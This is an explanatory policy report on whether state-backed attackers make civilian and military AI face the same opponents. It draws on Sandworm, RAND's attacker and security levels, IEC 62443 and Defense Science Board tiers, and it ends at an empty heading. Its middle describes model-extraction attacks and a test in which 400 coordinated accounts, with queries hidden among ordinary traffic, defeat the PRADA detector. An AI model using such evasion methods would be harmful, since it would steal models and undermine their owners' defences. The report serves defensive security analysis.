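# Do state-backed attackers erase the difference between civilian and military adversaries?

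## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift sensor data, pick out targets and guide weapons. Writers on AI policy often treat these uses as a separate category because hostile states study military systems and try to make them fail. Critics answer that hostile states also break into civilian power, water and telephone networks, work against the moderation systems of social platforms and target the companies that build AI. They argue that an attacker's money, skill and time matter, whichever sector it attacks. The dispute affects decisions such as how much protection a civilian AI system needs and whether the lessons of military security apply to it.

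A water utility runs a control network, the computers that open valves and start pumps (engineers call such computers operational technology). An army runs a targeting system, which turns intercepted messages, images and locations into a list of things to strike. The same foreign government may want to get into both, which raises the question of whether the utility and the army face the same adversary.

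Russia is the nearest real case. Several governments attribute the hacking group Sandworm to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to *APT44* (2024) by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. On the military side, *Unearthing APT44* (Roncone, Black and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-running campaign in which the group helped Russian troops near the front extract communications from captured mobile devices to gather targeting data. The group also sought data from apps specific to the Ukrainian military, according to The Record's *Sandworm hackers play ‘central role’ in Russia’s cyberwar with Ukraine*.

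In January 2024 a self-described hacktivist group, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, posted videos in which it appeared to manipulate the control screens of water utilities in Poland and the United States. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant counts the group among Sandworm's public personas. Mandiant could not confirm the break-ins or tie them to Sandworm, though TechTarget noted that officials at the affected US utilities had acknowledged incidents. Sandworm may well have broken into both military systems and water utilities, but the evidence is much stronger for the military systems.

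### State-backed attackers

A state-backed attacker is a group, which may be a private contractor, that works for a government, is paid by one or acts at its direction. Military hacking units are the clearest case. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, judged that the GRU's units are probably organs of the Russian state under the international rules on state responsibility, and put Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army in the same category.

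Below that level, the categories are less distinct. Chatham House sorted Russia's hackers by their closeness to the state: military units, groups under close direction, criminals whom the state tolerates, and hosting companies with no direct state relationship. Groups rebrand, split and move between these categories, and experts have no agreed definition of a "cyber proxy". An older scheme, in Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012), distinguishes attacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, calls an operation state-backed even if a state has only encouraged it.

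The definition used here is narrower than Interface's because it excludes volunteers whom a government merely encourages. Such volunteers lack the state's budget and staff, which are the subject of the argument about resources. International law is narrower still. It holds a state at war responsible for groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and Chatham House notes that merely financing or equipping hackers does not meet that test. A firm paid by a ministry can therefore be a state-backed attacker under this report's definition without the ministry being legally responsible for what the firm does.

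Often nobody outside the intelligence services knows which description fits. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported in August that groups linked to Iran were suspected of a spree of attacks on US water systems. Such a suspicion is weaker evidence of state involvement than a formal attribution by several governments.

### Military adversaries, civilian systems and pressure

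The Australian armed forces' definition of an adversary, given in The Forge's *JMAP Glossary*, is a party "acknowledged as potentially hostile" against which "the use of force may be envisaged". Security specialists use the word more broadly, according to the IT Law Wiki, which gives both usages. They also include criminals, political groups, rogue employees and anyone else who means to do damage.

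The military definition of an adversary depends on the relation between two parties, not on the target. If a country expects that it may have to fight Russia, Russia is its adversary in the military sense whether Russian hackers enter an army headquarters or a waterworks. Taken literally, this definition would settle the question, but we would learn nothing about attacks on civilian targets. This report therefore uses "military adversary" to mean a state or organised force that attacks armed forces and their systems, or prepares to, for advantage in a fight.

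Even with that definition, some attacks on civilian targets are military acts. Chatham House gives the example of a civilian hacker who blacks out a power grid so that an army can attack more easily. Under the law of war, the hacker could lose a civilian's protection from attack while helping the army.

A civilian system is one that a non-military body runs mainly for non-military users. It is usually easy to establish who owns a system but much harder to classify its use, because armies also depend on public telephone lines, ports and electricity. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) reports a warning from several governments that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, was preparing attacks on civilian networks that would also "impede military readiness". Official categories are not much help, since governments disagree about what counts as critical infrastructure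 and some keep their lists secret. Interface points out that German cybersecurity law covers only some hospitals, so an attack on a small one might fall outside the category and still kill patients.

Adversarial pressure is the amount of deliberate effort that opponents spend on making a system fail, leak or misjudge. Accidents and faults, such as a burst pipe or a badly trained model, don't count. Pressure also differs from harm, since an intruder can spend years inside a network without breaking anything, and an attack that takes little effort can do real damage. Between November 2023 and January 2024, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*, attackers took over at least 75 industrial controllers made by Unitronics through default or missing passwords, which takes very little effort per device.

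### Capability, intent and access

Security analysts usually assess a threat by asking whether an attacker has the means (capability), the will (intent) and a way in (access). A contributor to SecurityWeek traced this practice to military rules of engagement that let people engage a threat only if it had shown capability, opportunity and intent together. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, counts opportunity as part of capability and adds "targeting", meaning how narrowly and persistently an attacker pursues one organisation. An oil and gas industry standard, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Threat*, mentions only capability and intent.

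One reason for the split is that an attack needs all three, so a defender who removes any one of them is safe for the time being. Another is that the three have different causes, which matters more for comparing a waterworks with an army.

Capability depends mostly on the attacker. A skilled team that moves from attacking an army's network to attacking a utility's keeps its tools and training, but it has to learn how the utility's pumps work. MITRE rightly includes knowledge in capability, and some of that knowledge applies to only one target.

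Intent depends on politics and timing. *People's Republic of China Cyber Threat*, a page by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2024 assessment that Beijing would consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure and military assets if it believed a major conflict was imminent. On that reading, the intent to break a waterworks appears with the crisis, though the ability may have existed for years. MITRE's account of intent also covers the consequences an attacker wants to avoid. A government that fears retaliation may stop short of what its technicians could do, and Interface found that the operators of state hacking campaigns carefully weigh the political costs and the risk of retaliation.

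Access depends largely on the defender. An army can keep a targeting system off the public internet and put guards around it. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) cites speakers at a security conference who said that a small water utility typically has one to three technical employees, each covering several jobs, and relies heavily on contractors.

To name the attacker, then, is to know a good deal about capability and rather little about intent and access.

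### The argument in numbered steps

The case for saying that state-backed attackers have erased the difference runs as follows.

1. States attack civilian systems.
2. The same organisations attack military systems.
3. The adversarial pressure on a system depends on who attacks it, whoever owns it.
4. So it makes no difference to the pressure whether a system is civilian or military.

Few people dispute premise 1. Roncone and colleagues attribute the disruption of Ukraine's power grid in the winters of 2015 and 2016 to Sandworm, which also disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

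Premise 2 is well supported for spying. In NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and agencies from twelve other countries warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were targeting telephone, transport, hotel and military networks around the world. They linked the activity to companies that supply both China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian service, and the People's Liberation Army. The support is weaker for sabotage, because Sandworm is unusual. Roncone and colleagues note that most state-backed groups specialise in one mission, such as collecting intelligence, wrecking networks or spreading propaganda, while Sandworm combines them. We therefore can't infer from its record that a typical group that spies on an army would also sabotage a waterworks.

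The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Let E(a, t) be the effort that attacker a spends on target t. The total pressure on t is the sum of E(a, t) over all the attackers that go after it. Premise 3, read strictly, means that each attacker spends the same effort on every target it attacks. But the total pressure also depends on how many attackers choose t, which the premises don't specify.

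The systems an attacker chooses can face far more pressure than the average system of their kind. In an invented example, a state group spends 100 units of effort on each system it picks, and it picks all 50 of an enemy's targeting systems and 50 of its 100,000 water districts. Each chosen district is under as much pressure as a targeting system, but the average district is under only 0.05 units, two thousand times less. A former White House cyber official quoted by MeriTalk estimated that the United States has roughly 100,000 water districts. In July 2026, more than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days, and TechRadar reported similar incidents in at least 12 states. That was a serious wave of attacks, but it reached only a tiny share of the country's utilities.

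Defenders of the argument can answer with a weaker conclusion, that a target's sector makes no difference once a state has chosen it. This is easier to defend and is enough for many purposes. If a foreign intelligence service is already in a utility's network, the utility's manager gains little from hearing that the average utility has no such intruder.

People who think military systems face a special kind of opponent generally accept that states attack both sectors, but they reject premise 3. They think a state's intent changes with the target, since it holds back in civilian networks in peacetime for fear of the response and has much less reason to do so against an army it is fighting. Some also want to narrow premise 1. Much of what states do in civilian networks is espionage, which governments grudgingly tolerate from one another, and these critics think "attack" is too strong a word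 for it.

People who put the attacker's resources first accept premise 3 and take "who attacks" to mean "with what resources". They would rank an opponent on something like the US research institute RAND's scale, which runs from amateurs to the best-funded state operations, and would expect opponents of the same rank to put the same pressure on any target. Others take a middle position, granting that the pressure may be equal but denying that it has equal results, because an army has soldiers and specialists to defend it, while a rural water district may have one technician.

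### Attacks on networks, on AI and with AI

The examples so far are about pumps, phones and power grids, but the original dispute was about AI. People mix up three kinds of event when they move from one subject to the other.

A network attack is a break-in to computers, whether or not they run AI. The intrusions into water and power companies are network attacks. An intruder who controls a utility's network could presumably also tamper with an AI program running on it, but the break-in alone is not evidence that anyone has tried to fool or steal AI.

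An attack on AI targets the AI system itself. The attacker may feed a model misleading inputs or copy its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Someone who rewords banned posts until they pass a platform's automatic filter is also attacking an AI system, though with few resources.

An attack with AI uses AI to make the attacker more capable against any sort of target, whether or not the target owns any AI. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* gives examples from US government guidance, including self-directing malware and the use of AI to trick people into giving up information.

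CISA draws part of this distinction. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, the agency separates attacks that use AI from attacks that target AI systems, and has a third category for failures in design and implementation. These failures involve no opponent, so they put no adversarial pressure on a system. The guidelines have no category for ordinary break-ins because they are about AI risk.

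Only attacks on AI show directly that civilian AI faces state opponents. The other two kinds of event support the claim indirectly. Network intrusions show that states are willing to enter civilian systems, and attacks that use AI show that they may be getting better at it. Some cases are hard to classify. MeriTalk's speakers warned that a small water district may supply a data centre with cooling water, so an attacker could shut down the computers by stopping the pumps. The target would be a water network, but the purpose might be to harm AI. Classifying this as an attack on AI would require evidence of that purpose, which investigators rarely have.

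The two sides disagree on five questions of fact. What have states done inside civilian systems, apart from looking around? Do they show restraint there that they don't show against armed forces? Have they targeted civilian AI itself, or only networks near it? Do an attacker's resources predict how much harm it does? And when a state attacks a civilian system, who has to defend it, and with what?

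## The case that military systems face a different kind of opponent

Most people who think armies face a different kind of opponent argue that a wartime enemy has reasons to study a system, and ways of attacking it, that a peacetime hacker lacks. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, bases his argument on the habits of armed forces, and some scholars of cyber conflict base theirs on what hacking can and can't achieve.

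### The enemy in war

Scharre (2019), a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the case most plainly. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that military AI systems will break, that they will have accidents and that "they will be manipulated intentionally by adversaries". He called war "far more complex and adversarial than driving or commercial flying". The comparison with driving is partly about data. Waymo's self-driving cars had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, and the company was simulating another 10 million every day. Armies have almost no data from real wars to test their systems on, because wars are rare and exercises can't fully reproduce them.

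The argument is that an enemy in war studies a system continuously, may use physical force against it, accepts heavy losses and gains directly from each failure. The evidence for these claims differs considerably, so this section considers each one separately.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives an example from nuclear strategy. Drones and AI might one day track the trucks that carry a country's mobile missiles, but the country would presumably be working hard to hide them. He thinks this is one reason an attacker would hesitate. A self-driving car doesn't face an opponent working to hide what it needs to detect.

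But Scharre picked driving and flying, where hardly anyone is trying to make the machine fail. Civilian AI also detects fraudulent payments and malware, both on his own list of uses, and the people behind them have good reason to study it. He also describes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes, partly because people took advantage of predictable trading programs. Scharre responds that regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, while no outside authority can pause a war. That is a real difference in how much damage an opponent can do, but it is little evidence of how hard the opponent tries.

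One could test the claim by measuring how long a new defence lasts. If fraudsters got past a new filter about as quickly as an enemy army got past a new battlefield system, opponents' continuous study of defences would not be unique to war.

Military opponents can attack AI systems by physical means that fraudsters don't use. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, reports a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. She lists attacks that range from stealing a model's weights to blinding a surveillance aircraft's sensors or destroying the hardware. Hackers, jamming units, special forces and missile units might all take part. An army can also capture a drone and take it apart, or put out decoys that fool a target-recognition program without anyone touching a computer.

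But states at war also use force against civilian property. The experts Kunertova consulted named four likely moves against military AI, two of which were damaging undersea cables and spying in suppliers' private laboratories. Civilians can own both kinds of target. The strikes on Gulf data centres are another example. Whether an attacker uses physical force therefore depends more on whether there is a war than on whether the target is an army or a company. Even this weaker claim would be false if state agents regularly sabotaged civilian AI facilities in peacetime.

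A government at war will spend money and lives on an advantage it may never get, whereas a thief gives up when theft is no longer profitable. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note in *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) that Germany in the Second World War moved funds from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

This has more to do with state attackers than with their targets, since a foreign intelligence service that spends years inside a telephone company isn't trying to turn a profit either. Everything in the previous paragraph is consistent with ranking opponents by their resources. To show that the target's sector matters, one would need evidence that the same state puts more resources into breaching an army's network than a utility's. Security firms could look at what a known group does after defenders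 remove it. If it returned to civilian victims as often and as persistently as to military ones, the claim that the sector matters would be wrong.

Military opponents gain more directly when a system fails. When a program overlooks a tank, the crew survives and can shoot back within minutes. A foreign state that breaks a hospital's appointment software gets nothing comparable. I find this the most persuasive of the four claims, but the difference in direct gain doesn't match the division between civilian and military systems very closely.

 

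Kunertova thinks an adversary is comparatively unlikely to attack the AI that NATO uses to predict when equipment will need maintenance. By contrast, a government running fake accounts gains every time a civilian platform's filter misses one. The gain seems to depend on what a system does, and a defence ministry's payroll program has more in common with a supermarket's than with a targeting system. If attacks on military AI clustered on a few functions, and attackers targeted the rest no more often than similar civilian software, whether a system is military or civilian would explain very little about how often it is attacked.

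There is little data on the military half of these comparisons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to build a team that tests military AI by attacking it. Researchers have shown that they can corrupt training data, fool cameras with printed patches and copy models. DARPA says they usually did so in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield. It adds that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that the military has not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to do real harm.

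So the sector version is mostly a prediction about war. It may still be true, since armies have good reasons to hide both their failures and their successes. Better records might not settle the question, though. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which summarises research for the British foreign ministry, warns that people may struggle to tell a deliberate attack on an AI system from an ordinary malfunction. RAND's researchers considered AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure together, and expect attacks on AI to become easier for non-state groups.

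Kunertova disputes the sector version more directly. She argues that putting AI into military systems creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ because NATO could lose its ability to see, decide and act under pressure. On her account, a commander has more to lose than a factory manager, which is a good reason to spend more on defence but not evidence of a different opponent. Her findings rest on interviews, desk research and a closed workshop, so they are expert judgements rather than measurements.

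### A test with 400 simulated accounts

In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) draw a sharper contrast between the sectors and test part of it. Most of them work for the German arm of Thales, a defence company. They study model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. An enemy with a copy of a military model can use it to practise fooling the original without sending the original any more queries.

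They argue that existing defences come largely from civilian settings and assume isolated attackers, "whereas NATO must assume coordinated, well-resourced, and adaptive adversaries". For their test, they trained a small program to recognise handwritten digits and protected it with PRADA, a 2018 defence that looks for unusual patterns in each user's queries. They then simulated four situations, each with 2,500 malicious queries.

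| Simulated attack | Malicious queries flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 46% | 100% |
| 400 accounts, each checked separately | 0% | none |
| 400 accounts, checked together | 83% | 100% |
| 400 accounts, checked together, with the queries hidden among many ordinary ones | 99% | about 1% |

The defence missed the 400 accounts because each sent too few queries to trigger the check. Checking all the accounts together worked until the attackers added ordinary traffic, after which about 99 of every 100 alarms were false, so an operator would soon stop looking at them.

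These are useful results about one old defence, but they don't support the contrast between civilian and military opponents. The experiment involved no military system or real attacker, and it didn't compare sectors. The rows differ in the number of accounts and the disguise. A criminal with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could presumably manage 400 accounts, and Schwarzer and colleagues mention that botnets have become easily available. They also group military systems with energy grids and smart cities throughout, which suggests that they see well-resourced attackers as the problem in any sector.

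The claim about civilian defences also has a narrow basis. It rests on a few published methods, and Schwarzer and colleagues cite another that does try to detect coordinated attackers. A company that sells access to a model may link suspicious accounts in ways it never publishes. Coordinated attackers can also reach its service more easily than a targeting system on a closed network, because anyone can open an account. But Schwarzer and colleagues expect military networks to become more open, with many users and shared services across allied forces.

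Operators' logs could show whether military systems face a different kind of opponent. The claim would hold if military services faced coordinated campaigns while comparable civilian services faced mostly lone attackers, but not if both faced coordinated campaigns.

### Sullivan's argument from the armed forces themselves

Sullivan's argument in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) doesn't depend on military and civilian systems facing different attackers. He starts from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread slowly because institutions are cautious, rules get in the way and new systems cost a lot to fit into old routines. They make an exception for military AI, which Sullivan tries to explain. He presents his explanation as personal opinion, not US Army policy.

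His first reason is incentives. A doctor who relies on an unproven tool risks a lawsuit, and a company director answers to shareholders, so both tend to wait. An officer who waits may face an enemy who is already using such a tool. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger danger than fielding AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. Under the strategy, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their resources reviewed.

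Armed forces also pass on many of the consequences of their mistakes to others. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for competing systems, and taxpayers bear the loss if some of them fail. People near the fighting bear other consequences. By Sullivan's figures, AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The law of war applies its test of expected civilian harm to each strike separately, so a longer list of lawful targets can mean many more civilian deaths without any single strike breaking the rules.

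The last reason is that secrecy can hide a military system's mistakes. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but when a targeting program picks the wrong building, the people who would know may be dead and the records are probably classified. Such mistakes are common even without AI. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

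Sullivan's argument bears on adversaries if we separate effort from weakness. Let E(a, t) again be the effort that attacker a spends on target t, and let w(t) be the harm that each unit of effort does there. The harm is then roughly E(a, t) × w(t). Suppose the critics are right, and a state spends 100 units on an army's system and 100 on a bank's. If the army rushed its system into service and nobody outside has checked it, w might be 3 for the army and 1 for the bank, and the same attacker would do three times the harm. (The numbers are invented, and Sullivan uses no such formula.)

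Secrecy could also push w the other way, because a system is harder to fool when the enemy knows nothing about it. For roughly this reason, Kunertova recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI opaque to adversaries. Sullivan's argument is stronger when flaws are easy to find from outside, as when a camera can't see through smoke, while Kunertova's is stronger when an attacker would need to know how the model works.

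Horowitz raises a different objection, that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities and "want their systems to work". He considers the difficulty of validating AI a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military. He is writing about nuclear forces, where caution is greatest, so he and Sullivan may both be right about different parts of the same military. Horowitz and Scharre wrote for CNAS in 2021 that military adoption of AI looked like the routine adoption of earlier information technology. The contracts and strategy that Sullivan cites are more recent, and are better evidence of the pace of adoption.

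Companies rush too, however. Horowitz and Scharre note that the race to beat competitors to market seems to have made accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots more likely. The two sectors also now share some software. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), military and industry sources say that operators of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for sorting battlefield data, interact with it through Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. An opponent who studies the public version of Claude may learn something about the version the military uses. This makes it harder to treat military AI as a separate technology, but Sullivan's point about institutions still holds, because a company and an army can buy the same model and check its work very differently.

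Sullivan's case would fail if the Pentagon found and fixed errors in its AI about as fast as hospitals and banks do. Testing this would require inspectors with security clearances to compare how long faults last in military and civilian systems. The secrecy he describes keeps outsiders from making that comparison, so his claim is hard to confirm or refute.

### Spying in peacetime, fighting in war

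Scholars of cyber conflict offer a reason to divide opponents by purpose and time. Thomas Rid set out the best-known version in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Following the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, he counts an act as war only if it is violent or potentially violent, is a means of forcing the enemy to do something, and has a political purpose. He argued that no cyber attack on record met all three conditions, and that politically motivated hacking was a new form of old activities: sabotage, which damages a system; espionage, which steals information; and subversion, which undermines trust in an authority.

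Applying this to military AI requires another step. In peacetime, a water or phone company faces spies and the occasional saboteur. An army at war faces them too, along with an enemy trying to kill its soldiers. If so, the company's opponents and the army's have different aims, even when the same government directs them.

However, Rid classifies acts rather than targets, so his categories don't separate civilian systems from military ones. Attacks on an army's computers and on a power station can both meet his definition of sabotage. His categories do give some support to a division between peace and war, but that division would fail if a state attacked civilian systems as destructively in peacetime as in wartime. Both sides of the argument can cite the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, because Russia was backing an armed conflict in eastern Ukraine but was not openly at war with the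 country. A clearer case, such as a cyber attack that killed people in order to force a government to give way, would refute Rid's own thesis.

A division between peace and war may not protect civilians once a war begins. The US intelligence agencies' 2024 warning about Beijing covered civilian infrastructure as well as military assets. An older example, from Horowitz and Scharre, shows how war changed attackers' behavior in ways that harmed civilians. Before the First World War, the rules of naval warfare limited which ships a navy could attack and how. Submarines could hardly obey those rules without surfacing and exposing themselves, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare, whose victims included merchant ships.

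Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains why hacking might suit peacetime better than battle. It argues that improving an operation's speed (how quickly it takes effect), intensity (how much damage it does) or control (how far the attacker can steer the result) tends to make the other two worse, because hackers work inside a system that someone else built and runs. They need time to find a weakness, learn how the system behaves and stay hidden. If they hurry, they are more likely to be discovered or to cause something they didn't intend. If they want a large effect, they have to interfere with more of a system that they only partly understand.

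A general who wants to cut the power in one city next Tuesday can hit a substation with a missile that day and know roughly what it will destroy. A team of hackers might need a year or more to prepare, and might lose its access the week before. Long preparation matters much less to a spy service, because a stolen document is useful whenever it arrives. On this reasoning, states will mostly hack civilian systems in peacetime and mostly shoot at armies in war, so utilities will face slow, quiet intruders and front-line units will face fast, open attack.

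As with Rid's argument, the trade-off applies to a way of attacking rather than to a sector, so hackers inside an army's network face the same limits as hackers inside a power company. Many attacks on battlefield AI avoid the trade-off because a decoy or a jammer works from outside and needs no hidden access. This is a good argument for a difference between military and civilian opponents, since an enemy on the battlefield can confuse an AI system at once and in full view. But anyone who can post on a social platform can also test its filter from outside, so the argument applies to any system that takes in material from strangers, whoever owns it.

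A state can also ease the trade-off by doing the slow work early. If it gets into a power company's network years before a crisis, it may be able to act quickly when the crisis comes. Maschmeyer's reasoning suggests that waiting is risky, because it gives the company more time to notice the intruder or replace the equipment. His theory would be in doubt if a state repeatedly used hacking alone to cause damage that was quick, severe and confined to the intended target. AI that sharply cut the time needed to learn an unfamiliar control system would make such operations more likely.

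## The case that attacker resources matter more than sector

Few attackers can afford years of quiet preparation. People who think an attacker's resources matter more than the target's sector therefore advise defenders to ask how many skilled people an opponent can assign, for how long and with what budget, and then to choose protections to match. On this view, an engineer at a power company and an officer at an air base who expect attacks from the same team of hackers have much the same problem.

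The best support for this position comes from people with a practical purpose, who wanted to tell organisations how much security they need.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent the theft of advanced AI models, has the most detailed scale. It draws on interviews with about 30 specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, and sorts hacking operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting the know-how behind the models, keeps the same levels. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

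| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
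| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

OC1 covers hobbyists and more experienced hackers who try the same attack on everyone. An OC2 attacker is a lone professional, or a skilled group that isn't trying very hard. OC3 includes well-known criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists and industrial spies. RAND also includes disgruntled employees in OC3. They have much less money and skill than a gang but already have access to sensitive material. Both belong at the same level because a robust defence against either costs about the same.

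At OC4, hackers work alongside people who recruit agents or get into buildings, and their government can give them legal cover and intercept communications for them. OC5 operations have all of this on a far larger scale.

The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. The same intelligence agency might run both OC4 and OC5 operations, so a defender who knows only that an agency is behind an attack could misjudge the operation's budget by a factor of 100.

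RAND estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. These are informed estimates that outsiders can't check. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but that figure doesn't show how large each one was. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

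The definitions compare operations by capability rather than staff size. If AI made a team of ten as effective as 100 specialists, the team's operations would arguably count as OC4, although the team would still lack a state's legal cover.

### Stopping each level

RAND pairs each level of attacker with a security level (SL). An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, an SL2 system most opportunistic professionals, an SL3 system criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most of the standard operations of leading states. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

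An organisation can reach SL1 with commercial security products, regular software updates and two-factor login. SL2 requires it to apply basic security measures everywhere and to keep model weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, it has to assume that the attacker has a helper inside or knows of an unreported software flaw, so it limits the number of people who can reach the weights and puts two independent layers of security around them. SL4 requires four layers, with critical protections built into hardware because software alone is not enough. SL5 requires eight layers and a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies of the model that customers use.

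In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. It thought SL5 was impossible at the time, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still thought organisations might need government help with some measures at the two highest levels.

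Hospitals, water companies and many military offices buy off-the-shelf products. If these products can't keep out a determined state, they can't protect either civilian or military networks from one, which supports the case that an attacker's resources matter more than the sector.

But the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 security would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do, so RAND's scale is more reliable for amateurs and criminals than for states, the attackers in dispute here.

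### How factories and armed forces rank attackers

Industrial engineers ranked attackers by their means before RAND did. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the control systems that run factories, refineries and power plants. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) is the part that contains the technical requirements, including how users identify themselves and how a plant divides up its network. It links each requirement to one or more of four security levels.

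The IEC 62443 security levels share RAND's abbreviation, SL, but are defined differently. SL1 protects only against casual or accidental access, which is why the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends that plants start at SL2. *IEC 62443 Standard*, a summary by the control equipment maker Schneider Electric, describes the SL2 attacker as an isolated individual with simple means and generic skills. According to *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a page on PERA's industrial engineering website, SL3 protects against deliberate attack by people with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to control systems. At SL4, the resources are "extended" and the motivation is high.

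These definitions don't depend on whether the plant makes beer or ammunition. Schneider Electric writes "Nation State" beside SL4, but PERA's definition doesn't mention states, so a rich enough criminal group would also qualify.

ISASecure, a certification programme for industrial products, notes that control systems have moved from their makers' own technology to common products such as Microsoft Windows. As a result, more of an intruder's skills now carry over from one sector to another.

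But IEC 62443's levels take into account attackers' motivation as well as their means, and motivation may depend on the target. Suppose a well-funded state unit has only a mild interest in a small waterworks. Its resources fit SL4, but its motivation is too low for that level. RAND avoids this problem by counting only what attackers spend on the operation in question, so a state that doesn't care much about a target ranks lower on its scale.

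PERA reports that many companies also prefer security levels based on the consequences of an attack. The lowest level means no protection is needed, and the next covers a mild inconvenience such as a nuisance alarm. PERA explains that levels based on attackers make it hard to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company might spend money on. A plant manager who must choose between a better firewall and a new safety valve needs to know how bad each failure would be. The standard leaves room for this. IEC explains that engineers divide a plant into zones, or groups of equipment with similar risks, and set a target level for each zone according to threat and risk, so one refinery could need several levels.

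The consequences also affect which defences are suitable. IEC warns that security measures must not stop a plant from performing its essential functions, while RAND's SL5 puts security ahead of keeping a system running. An AI company can take a model offline for a day to protect it, but a water company can't shut off its supply. So two defenders facing the same opponent could need quite different protections.

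The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used a similar ranking for military systems in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). It sorted attackers into six tiers by skill and resources. Those in Tiers I and II mostly use known weaknesses. Those in Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and many years creating weaknesses in systems that are otherwise well protected. The Board thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had reached the top two tiers.

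The Board's example of a created weakness is Operation Gunman. From the late 1970s, 16 ordinary IBM electric typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad sent every keystroke to Soviet intelligence. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off. The operation targeted diplomatic offices, so even the most elaborate operations were not necessarily aimed at the military.

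The Board recommended a different response for each pair of tiers. Good defences could stop Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the Pentagon would also need ways to limit the damage from successful attacks. Against Tiers V and VI, it would have to rely partly on deterrence, because it could never fully defend its systems. The Board considered protecting every military system from the most advanced attackers "neither feasible nor affordable", so it suggested isolating a small force that would still work after such an attack, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds.

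This is probably the best evidence that a system's sector doesn't determine how much protection it needs. The 20 aircraft and the rest of the fleet belong to the same air force, but the Board would have protected them against different attackers. However, besides ranking attackers, the Board also considered what adversaries intended, how vulnerable a system was and what would happen if it failed.

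### An AI laboratory and a recruiting office

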